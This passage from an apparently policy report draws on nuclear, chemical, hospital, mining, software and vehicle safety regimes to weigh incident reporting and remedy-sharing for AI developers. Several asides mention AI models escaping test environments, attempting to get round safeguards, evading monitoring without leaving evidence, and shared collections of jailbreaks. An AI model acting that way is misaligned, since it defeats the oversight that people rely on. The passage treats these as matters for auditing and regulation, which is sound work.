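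Insurance gives owners a reason to welcome these visits. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of the other plants must help pay. Jack Devanney, a critic of the nuclear regulator, argues that Three Mile Island made owners realise they were insuring each other. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney thinks a plant could hardly get insurance without it.

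INPO's criticism is hard to ignore because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. Joseph Rees, the political scientist who wrote the main history of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO has twice taken its assessment of a plant to the commission, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. INPO can usually settle matters privately because plant owners know it may otherwise go to the commission.

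In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits this arrangement with transforming safety at American plants. But the book is a case study, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. The two bodies still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's latest account of its nuclear safety to other governments.

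The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which the president set up after the 2010 spill, considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, wanted a similar body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission gave its chapter on the industry the motto "Safety is not proprietary", and argued that the industry needed both government oversight and reform by the companies themselves.

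The motto suits nuclear power better than it suits oil or AI. As King and Lenox point out, there were few nuclear companies, and regulation limited competition between them. A utility in Ohio lost no customers if one in Florida learned to run its reactors better, whereas Company A would lose $20 million if its rivals copied its filter.

### Chemical companies without an enforcer

Chemical companies tried to regulate themselves without the backing of a regulator like the NRC. Their trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation, above all the one that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no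 iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

The association also held many workshops where members could share methods for reducing pollution. If sharing alone were enough, members should have improved faster than other companies.

King and Lenox tested this with federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and they didn't improve any faster afterwards. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They are therefore more confident that the programme didn't help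 than that it did harm. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

Accidents seem to have followed a different pattern. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from existing differences between members and non-members, they used regulatory pressure over pollution. This pressure affected whether a company joined, and they assumed it did not affect the company's accident rate. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants each year.

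Other estimates for the same years put pollution from members' plants about 16% above that of comparable plants. Managers' self-interest could explain both results. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours, so managers have more reason to follow good advice about preventing explosions. If that is right, AI companies will readily use shared methods for stopping a model from deleting customers' files, but they may need a regulator's encouragement to use methods that mainly protect strangers.

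Self-regulation can also weaken a company's reason to help its rivals. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident harmed the others less after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. If membership of a respected industry body cut Company A's loss from an epidemic linked to a rival from $5 billion to $2 billion, sharing the filter would save it only $2 million instead of $5 million.

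Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a later study of the programme. None of the results above covers that stricter version.

### Harm that hospitals never record

A hospital can report a mistake only if its staff notice and record it. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals had missed 86% of the events that harmed patients, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review.

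The inspector general repeated the exercise more recently with 299 harmful events that its reviewers had found among 770 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2018. It asked the hospitals what they had recorded, and 154 of them replied about 266 of the events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and that the answers were unclear for another 16%.

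The fall from 86% to 49% probably exaggerates the improvement. For the later figure, an event counted as captured if it appeared in any of a hospital's monitoring systems, not just its incident reports. The later figure would also be 65% if all the unclear cases were missing too.

Fear of punishment may not be the main reason hospital staff fail to report harm. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often left events out because they didn't consider them harm under their hospital's narrow definition, or because recording them wasn't standard practice. Promising staff confidentiality wouldn't fix either problem. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to any change.

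Compulsory reporting covered only a small part of the harm. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report to an outside body 15 of the 94 events they had definitely captured, according to Early (2025), in *Hospital 'harm events' slip through the cracks, HHS OIG finds*. Those 15 were about 6% of the 266 events in the survey. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, confirmed to the head of the Medicare agency that hospitals passed on few of the events they had captured. A regulator that relied on these reports would greatly underestimate how often hospitals harm patients.

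The inspector general could measure the gap only because its reviewers had looked for harm independently of hospitals' reports. It recommended that the government's hospital inspectors prioritize an existing rule that holds hospitals accountable for patient harm. Its records list that recommendation as closed without action in November 2025.

### What carries over to AI

Auditors could check AI companies in the same way. Developers can log what their models do, so an auditor could randomly sample 10,000 sessions in which models worked on their own and look for attempts to get round a safeguard. If the auditor found 20 attempts and the company's list of incidents included only 8 of them, the company would be missing about 60% of such attempts, which neither compulsory nor confidential reporting would reveal.

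One AI company's warnings should be fairly useful to others, though less so than warnings shared between airlines. Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft into the same airports, so TWA could have used United's warning unchanged. Each AI developer builds its own models, but those models often share weaknesses, and even mistakes in testing recur across companies, as the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed.

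AI also has plenty of small failures to learn from, but it is much less clear which of them matter. A damaged rail switch can plainly cause a derailment, and derailments were common enough at most of the rail sites for evaluators to see whether the reports helped. No one has seen a chatbot-assisted epidemic, so no one knows which of a filter's many small errors would come before one. For now, evaluators would have to judge an AI reporting system by its effect on lesser events, such as escapes from test environments, and hope that the same remedies prevent disasters.

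A pilot who admits to misreading an altitude reveals no trade secrets and nothing useful to criminals. But a report on Company A's split-request gap would help attackers until every developer had closed it, so an AI version of NASA's system couldn't put all its reports in a public database. The reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and competitors could often guess which company a report described. Multer and colleagues found a similar problem at small railroads, where coworkers could guess who had reported. These problems favour sending the details to a short list of engineers, as the FMF's members do with some vulnerabilities.

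AI engineers who report mistakes would also need a different kind of protection. The FAA can offer pilots leniency because it can suspend their licences, and the FRA can do the same for train drivers. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear their employer, which fears lawsuits and bad publicity. A government could forbid companies to punish engineers who report their own honest mistakes, and promise not to fine a company for a near miss that it reports promptly. It should still be able to punish a company for causing serious harm, just as a pilot can't escape responsibility for a crash by reporting it to NASA.

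Insurance like the nuclear industry's would change the incentives more. If a law made the five companies in the running example share the public's $100 billion loss equally, an epidemic would cost Company A $20 billion on top of its own $5 billion. Sharing the filter would then save it $25 million, more than the $20 million it would lose. Company A would also have a reason to inspect its rivals' filters. The scheme would work only if every company could pay its share, and Price-Anderson limits how much each plant owner must contribute.

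The AI industry has no equivalent of the NTSB yet. After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators could examine only the 18 days that OpenAI had agreed to. Confidential reporting can't solve this problem, because its analysts depend on what people choose to tell them. Only 50% to 60% of railroad workers respond when NASA calls with further questions. A board with the NTSB's powers could demand a company's logs after a serious incident and publish the cause. Unlike the NTSB, it would sometimes have to keep the details of an unrepaired weakness out of its public report.

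## Does disclosure make companies take more care?

Publishing the cause of an accident helps other companies learn from it. It may also make the company that had the accident more careful, because customers and investors could read about its next one too. Researchers test for this second effect by comparing companies whose failures become public with similar companies whose failures don't.

| Information | Who sees it | What researchers can compare it with |
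|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety violations in financial reports | Everyone | Mines whose owners don't file such reports |
| Software flaws | The vendor, then everyone after a deadline | Flaws that only the vendor knows about |
| Crashes of automated vehicles | Everyone | Very little |
| Crash details that companies mark as confidential | The regulator | Very little |

The measured improvements in mining and software come from public disclosure. There is much less evidence that a company takes more care when only a regulator reads its reports, and SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. (Confidential reports seem to have prevented some derailments, but by helping railroads find faults, not by exposing anyone.)

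### Mine records that investors could finally see

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of them publicly traded, must now use those reports to list serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths at their mines. American companies must also tell investors within four business days if an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger.

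The federal mine-safety agency had already been posting all this information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But the website had few visitors, and it was often hard to tell which parent company owned a mine. The new rule therefore made no new information public, but it changed who was likely to notice a bad safety record. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used the rule to measure the effect of this change in attention.

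They compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't. Their working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), gives these estimates for the mines under the new rule, relative to the others:

- Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11%.
- Injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work fell by 13%.
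- Coal mined per hour of work fell by 7.1%, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

The fall in injuries amounts to about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 full-time workers. The fall in productivity suggests that the companies changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone wouldn't slow mining.

The comparison group matters because mines might have become safer after the disaster even without the rule. Suppose injuries fell by 20% at the mines under the rule and by 8% at the others. Something else was also making mines safer, so the rule should be credited only with the 13% fall relative to the other mines.

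This method works only if the two groups would have had the same trend without the rule. Christensen and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the rule. They also looked at a 2006 safety law that Congress passed after another mining disaster and that applied to every mine. Both groups responded to it in much the same way, so companies that file with the SEC don't seem to react more strongly to disasters in general.

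Citations could have fallen because inspectors went easy on companies that now had to disclose violations to investors. The simplest way would have been to record serious violations as minor ones, which companies don't have to list, but minor citations fell too. The injury figures are harder to manipulate, because a death or a week's absence is difficult to hide and misreporting can lead to prison.

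Investor pressure is the most likely explanation for the improvement. Before the rule, share prices hardly moved when the agency posted an imminent-danger order on its website. Afterwards, they fell by an average of 0.7% over the five trading days following an order. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in a company during quarters when it announced an order, and funds that promise socially responsible investment reduced them most. However, the price evidence is statistically weaker than the injury evidence, and managers may have acted because they disliked signing a report that listed their violations.

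For AI, this suggests that putting already public information where investors will see it can be worthwhile. Developers' safety frameworks are public, but probably few investors read them. However, the mine owners were publishing the findings of government inspectors, who visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. Without inspectors, AI companies would be publishing their own assessments of their safety.

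### A deadline for software repairs

Software vendors face more direct pressure. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw usually gives the vendor a fixed time to repair it before making it public. CERT/CC, which coordinates these disclosures, has traditionally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, made 90 days a common standard.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) calls this time the protected period and treats its length as a way to influence the speed and quality of the patch. A vendor given three days may release a bad patch or none, but one with no deadline may leave the flaw until the next version of the product, and attackers could find it in the meantime.

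Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that publicly disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw would have nearly a 2.5% chance if the flaw were public. If those chances stayed constant, the average wait for a patch would fall from 100 days to a little over 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than mild ones.

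In a simple plot of repair times, however, vendors don't appear to fix publicly disclosed flaws faster. This is probably because people who find the most dangerous flaws tend to report them privately, and vendors hurry to fix those anyway. The estimate therefore depends on comparing flaws of similar severity. Unlike the mining study, it also has no sudden change in the law to separate the effect of disclosure from other influences.

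These disclosures described the flaw, and vendors still had to develop their own repairs. A similar deadline could push AI companies to fix weaknesses without forcing anyone to share a safety method. Company A could tell its rivals about the split-request gap and say when it would publish a general description.

Choosing that date would be harder than for most software, because retraining a filter may take longer than writing a patch, and several developers may have the same gap. Once an AI company has a fix, though, it can update its service for every customer at once, whereas a software vendor often has to wait for customers to install the patch. If Company A closes a shared gap in 10 days and Company B needs 60, a 45-day deadline leaves Company B's chatbot exposed for 15 days. A longer deadline would protect the public from attacks during those 15 days but give Company B less reason to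 hurry.

### The order on automated vehicles

Automated-vehicle companies resemble AI developers more than mine owners or most software vendors do. They compete to train machine-learning systems, release them to the public while still improving them, and learn a lot from failures that their rivals would also like to study.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes. Until then, the agency had few sources of timely crash reports, and they varied by manufacturer, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, as in Waymo's robotaxis. It also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver remains responsible.

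Near the start of the Trump administration in 2025, some people expected NHTSA to repeal the order, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recalls. The agency kept it but made it less demanding from June 16 of that year. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules:

| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
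|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck takes a vehicle away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the hitting |

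Companies no longer have to report any crash within a day, or file reports for months without crashes. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The agency estimates that reporting now takes the industry about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,300. With about 110 companies reporting, that averages around 175 hours each, or roughly one month of work for one employee.

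The order gives companies much less room to decide what counts as a crash than California's SB 53 gives AI developers to decide what counts as a critical safety incident. It covers any physical impact that allegedly causes damage or injury while the system is on or within 30 seconds after it turns off, so a company can't avoid reporting because its system handed control back to the driver a moment before impact. The duty to report begins when the company hears an allegation, even if it hasn't checked it. SB 53, by contrast, can require a company to judge whether its model's deception "materially increased catastrophic risk".

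NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, far more than the "dozens" of AI escapes that California's governor has counted. The agency says reports on driver assistance have informed "numerous" investigations. This is some evidence that mandatory reports help a regulator find problems, but it doesn't establish that having to file them made companies more careful.

The order doesn't require companies to report near misses. Some commenters on the rules wanted them included, and others wanted independent checks on the reports. NHTSA rejected both ideas, mainly because they would add work and because the checks would also delay reports.

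### What Tesla hides and Waymo publishes

NHTSA updates its public crash data every month, after removing personal details and anything a company has claimed as confidential business information. In its order, the agency limits what companies can claim and warns them that it intends to publish the rest. Under *Monsanto*, this warning makes it harder for a company to argue later that publication took its property.

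Tesla uses the confidentiality rules far more than other large carmakers. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, reports that Tesla redacts the description of what happened in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. It also redacts the software version and whether the system was meant to work on that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

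*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary. NHTSA can read Tesla's account, but other carmakers can't use it to check whether their own cars might stop in the same way.

Electrek (2026), a news site about electric transport, noted in March that Waymo, Zoox and Aurora published full descriptions of crashes involving their fully automated vehicles, but Tesla didn't. In May, Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 of its robotaxi crashes, which Electrek examined in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, so Tesla had been withholding a good deal of evidence in its favour.

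The descriptions also revealed that in two of the crashes, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help and an employee had taken over the driving remotely. One remote driver went over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July, Electrek (2026) reported a third crash with a remote driver, in Houston. A rival that lets staff drive its cars remotely would want to know about all three, but without the descriptions it would have learned little more than that some Teslas had hit objects at low speed.

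Tesla still withholds some information from the public. NHTSA asked it 21 questions about its new robotaxi, the Cybercab. In November, Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information.

Waymo's practice suggests that crash descriptions contain few valuable secrets. A competitor that reads about a car hitting a fence learns what to check, but not how to build a better car. The same would be true if an AI company described how its model escaped a test environment without publishing the code that now prevents such escapes.

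### Crashes without miles

Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, but its system isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Lambert, who is critical of Tesla's secrecy, thinks its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance on than any other carmaker's. Tesla may also hear about more of its crashes, if its cars send data back to the company while a competitor relies on complaints and news reports.

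NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order. It calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" and says it isn't designed for comparing companies, though investigators can ask for mileage later. Leaving out mileage is reasonable for deciding which crashes to investigate, but a customer choosing between two robotaxis needs to know how often each crashes per mile.

Fleet size alone can reverse the ranking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice about speeding in school zones, estimated Tesla's robotaxi fleet at 1,000 vehicles in October. If a fleet of that size drove 100 miles per car per day and crashed once every 500,000 miles, it would have six crashes in a 30-day month. A fleet of 100 cars that drove the same distance per car but crashed once every 100,000 miles would have three, although its crash rate per mile would be five times as high.

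Crashes also differ in kind. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later alleged that they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the data list this as a crash with a fixed object and a minor injury, though anyone who reads the description can see that it was very different from hitting a wall.

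Even a rate can mislead if one company's cars drive mostly on motorways and another's in city centres. Companies that calculate their own rates can choose a flattering comparison. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA in June about "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

An AI regulator would need a measure of use equivalent to miles. If Company A's models carry out 100 million tasks a month and make 20 attempts to evade a safeguard, while Company B's carry out 5 million and make five, Company B's rate is five times Company A's despite its lower count. The regulator should also compare similar tasks, because a model that manages live servers has many more opportunities to cause trouble than one that drafts emails.

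These gaps also make it very hard to tell whether the order has improved safety. NHTSA has no consistent crash reports from before 2021 and no mileage data since then, and the 2025 changes altered which crashes companies must report. Unlike the mine rule, the order also didn't exempt a large group of similar companies that could serve as a comparison.

### Why carmakers guard crash data

Companies are much less willing to share the data behind a crash, which can include video, sensor readings and engineers' labels, than a short description of it. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined why. In 2023 they interviewed 12 people at 12 organisations who worked with data from crashes and near misses, including the employee who called data "the new gold".

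The interviewees didn't regard privacy as the main obstacle, because their companies already blurred faces. They also thought sharing would be useful. One described test cars from many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and collecting the same data over and over. But they feared that safety data would reveal four things to a competitor:

- how the company defines a dangerous event;
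- how it has built its machine-learning system, including sensors and prototypes it hasn't released;
- where its vehicles tend to fail;
- who might be legally liable for a crash.

One team, for example, searched for images of a person lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists often end up there after a serious collision. A rival that saw how the team had sorted its data could copy this idea without spending months working it out. Several interviewees said that finding a safety problem could take more time and money than fixing it. One company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data.

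Reporting a failure can also mean sharing part of the remedy. One interviewee's job was to find images that a model had misread, add similar ones to its training data and test it again. A competitor that received those images would have much of the material for a repair. AI safety filters are similar, because a list of 10,000 successful jailbreaks is both a record of failures and good training data for a better filter. When members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange collections of jailbreaks, they may therefore be helping each other improve their filters as well as warning each other.

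Sandhaus and colleagues suggest ways for companies to share safety problems while keeping their solutions private. Companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a common simulator, where each would test its own system without revealing how it works. AI companies could do the same with a shared set of attacks, provided they kept it from attackers. Some interviewees were also more willing to share with universities, which would improve their companies' reputations without directly helping competitors.

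The study reports what employees believe and does not measure what their companies would lose by sharing. The researchers found participants through professional contacts, so they probably heard from people who were unusually willing to talk, and they acknowledge that the interviews reflect a Western viewpoint. Most interviewees thought their own company was ahead in some kind of data work, so at least some must have overestimated how much it had to lose.

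### Looking safer without being safer

When a number affects a company's reputation, improving the number often costs the company less than improving its safety. Christensen and colleagues cite research by Jin and Leslie (2003), which found that restaurant inspectors became more likely to give hygiene scores just above the grade cut-offs once customers could see the grades. If an A required 90 points, for instance, a kitchen that deserved 88 might get 90. Customers would then see more A grades even though some of the kitchens were no cleaner.

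Companies that classify their own incidents have even more opportunity to do this. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of its order, companies sometimes reported automated driving as driver assistance, and vice versa. Automated driving has stricter reporting rules, so a company has a reason to prefer the driver assistance label, though the errors went in both directions and may have been honest mistakes. An AI developer could similarly record an escape as a fault in its test equipment.

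A company can also avoid customers who make its record look worse. Suppose Company A had to publish how many dangerous biology requests got past its filter. It could lower that number by improving the filter or by no longer serving biology laboratories, which send most of the difficult requests. If the laboratories moved to Company B, whose filter is weaker, the public would be less safe.

The easiest way for a developer to look safer is to measure less. A developer that keeps its logs for a week will find fewer incidents than one that keeps them for a year. NHTSA reduces this problem by requiring companies to act on information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, and by checking police reports itself. That works for car crashes because they leave damage and witnesses, but an AI model that evades its monitoring may leave no evidence except the company's own logs.

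Companies have less reason to manipulate the figures in confidential reports, because customers and investors never see them. But confidentiality also removes the pressure that seems to have made the mines safer, which came from people knowing which company owned a dangerous mine. California's annual report on AI incidents will be anonymous, so it won't create that pressure. The state could instead name each developer and publish its number of incidents alongside a measure of use, while keeping the details of unfixed weaknesses secret. Independent auditors would have to check the numbers, because otherwise developers that reported honestly would look more dangerous than those that underreported.

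## Does sharing remedies weaken the incentive to invent them?

A company that publishes its crash reports still owns any invention it develops to prevent crashes. If rivals could copy the invention for free, the company might not pay for the research. This is the main argument for letting AI developers keep their safety methods proprietary. Carmakers have spread remedies in several ways: Volvo let rivals use its seat belt design for free, the largest American companies pooled their patents on smog controls, and 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic brakes.

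### The free seat belt

In 1958 Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer from the Swedish aviation industry, to run its safety work. The few seat belts then in use mostly fastened across the abdomen and could cause severe internal injuries in a high-speed crash. Bohlin designed a three-point belt in less than a year. Volvo introduced it in 1959 and received a US patent in July 1962, according to HISTORY.com's *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt*.

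Volvo at first fitted Nils Bohlin's three-point seatbelt only to cars for its home market. By 1963 all its cars had the belt in the front seats, and the company decided to let every carmaker use the design free, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* says that other three-point belts already existed, but that Bohlin's was the first practical one and other manufacturers quickly adopted it.

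Laws probably drove much of the belt's adoption, though. In 1967 Bohlin reported, from a study of 28,000 accidents, that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping to persuade the United States and several other countries to require the belts in front seats. The American requirement began in 1968, according to *Automotive History 101*, by the car dealer University Volvo. By then, carmakers had had about five years to fit the belt without paying Volvo, and if nearly all of them had done so, the government would have had little reason to require it. The free patent still helped, because legislators could require the belt without forcing every carmaker to pay a competitor.

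Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says people credit the belt with saving at least a million lives. The free patent can account for only part of that estimate, because a royalty of $1 per car would hardly have stopped anyone from fitting the belt, and the American patent would have expired in 1979 anyway.

Giving the belt away doesn't seem to have discouraged Volvo from safety research. It made headrests standard in 1970, for example. But Volvo chose to share one cheap invention after it had already paid for the research. A company that expects the law to make it share its next invention can decide not to start the research. Volvo could also expect some reward from its customers, who could see the belt and were protected by it, whereas Company A's customers can't see its filter, which mostly protects strangers.

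### The smog agreement

Smog controls are closer to the filter in this respect, because a driver who pays for one gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air. The American carmakers signed an agreement on these controls on July 1, 1955. Judge Manuel Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, describes its main terms and how the companies applied them:

- The companies licensed their patents on the devices to each other.
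- They exchanged all their technical data on the devices through a committee of their trade association.
- None of them would publish its development data, or offer a device to the public, unless all the others agreed.

The companies charged each other no royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the trade association. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California summarised the charge in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from others.

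TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that General Motors had developed a part that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer only $5 to $10. All cars had it from the 1963 models onward, but the government alleged that the companies could have installed it a year earlier and had agreed not to. It also alleged that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models, and that they relented only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want.

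Invented numbers can illustrate the government's theory. Suppose a device costs $10 per car and buyers won't pay extra for it. A carmaker that invents it might still hope to earn $3 per car in licence fees from rivals once the law requires every car to have one. Free licences remove that $3. The carmaker could also hope for good publicity from being first, but under the 1955 arrangement it needed its rivals' permission to announce the device. That left very little reason to be first, and some reason not to be, since regulators might require any device they knew worked.

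No court ever decided whether this happened. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation, and the companies refused to include any admission of liability. The settlement, which took effect in October 1969, barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

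States and cities then also sued, asking the courts to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. Judge Real dismissed their claims in 1973. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to some delay, but the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay wasn't at issue. He held that antitrust law exists to protect competition and can't be used to clean the air. An appeals court agreed in 1976, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

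The case therefore does not prove, as some people claim, that sharing remedies stops innovation. Even if the government was right about the delay, the need for everyone's consent is a likelier cause than the free licences. Real wrote that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself, although he called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular".

The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), which replaced the original settlement terms, makes similar distinctions. It banned agreements to delay installing a device, but allowed otherwise lawful joint research. It also ordered the carmakers to license pollution-control patents to anyone who asked, without charging royalties of their own. That order couldn't discourage new research, because it covered only patents issued or applied for before October 29, 1969. A company that wanted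 a cross-licence covering future patents generally had to file a copy with the Justice Department.

AI companies could draw the same distinctions. If Company A swaps a filter it has already built, it keeps most of its reason to build the next one. Promising to share every future method for free would weaken that reason considerably. Any exchange should leave each company free to use a shared method, and to say so publicly, without asking the others.

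### Twenty carmakers and one brake test

Carmakers can also spread a remedy without giving each other anything. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. In March 2016, 20 companies with more than 99% of the American market promised to make it standard (IIHS, 2016). IIHS, a research body funded by car insurers, and NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, had negotiated the pledge with the companies.

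The pledge set a performance test and left the design to each company. A car passed if it slowed by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The test was lenient, since a car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph passed even though it would still hit the obstacle, with 64% less energy. Each carmaker could develop its own system or buy one, so whoever invented a good system could still sell it.

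Adoption was uneven until the deadline approached. In the production year that ended in August 2020, ten companies fitted the brakes to more than 95% of their light vehicles, but five fitted them to fewer than half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). The slower companies caught up quickly at the end. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) gives the share of each company's light vehicles that had the brakes:

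| Company | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 73% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 75% | 99% |
| Maserati | 71% | 96% |
| Porsche | 70% | 96% |

All 20 companies had reached 95% by then. The sudden rise just before the deadline suggests that the pledge made a difference, although many companies would probably have fitted the brakes eventually without it. Progress on heavier vehicles also suggests that the pledge mattered. It gave companies until 2026 to include vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. In 2023, General Motors had fitted the brakes to just 6% of its vehicles in that range, but the last company met the target this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). However, the pledge set no separate minimum for heavier vehicles, so a company could comply while leaving many of them without the brakes.

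PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimates that automatic emergency braking cuts crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%. PARTS is a voluntary partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data through an independent non-profit. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, which the non-profit matched with police reports from 16 states. The records show whether a car left the factory with the system but not whether it was switched on, so the system may prevent more crashes than estimated when it is on. Versions that also brake for pedestrians cut frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%.

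The braking systems also kept improving. The estimated reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46% for the 2015–2017 models to 52% for the 2021–2023 models. A common minimum evidently didn't stop companies from going beyond it, perhaps because IIHS publicly rates better systems higher. IIHS replaced its original test with a harder one in 2024, and carmakers have responded to that too.

The federal rule is much more ambitious. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that it requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA adopted the rule in 2024, estimating that it would save at least 360 lives a year, and carmakers challenged it in court. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on November 24, the agency proposed moving the main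 deadline from 2029 to 2031 because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a safety group called the delay unnecessary.

The pledge therefore put basic automatic braking in nearly all new cars at least six years before the law will require a better version. It did less to produce automatic braking that works at high speed or at night, which companies still had to invent.

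### When sharing replaces research

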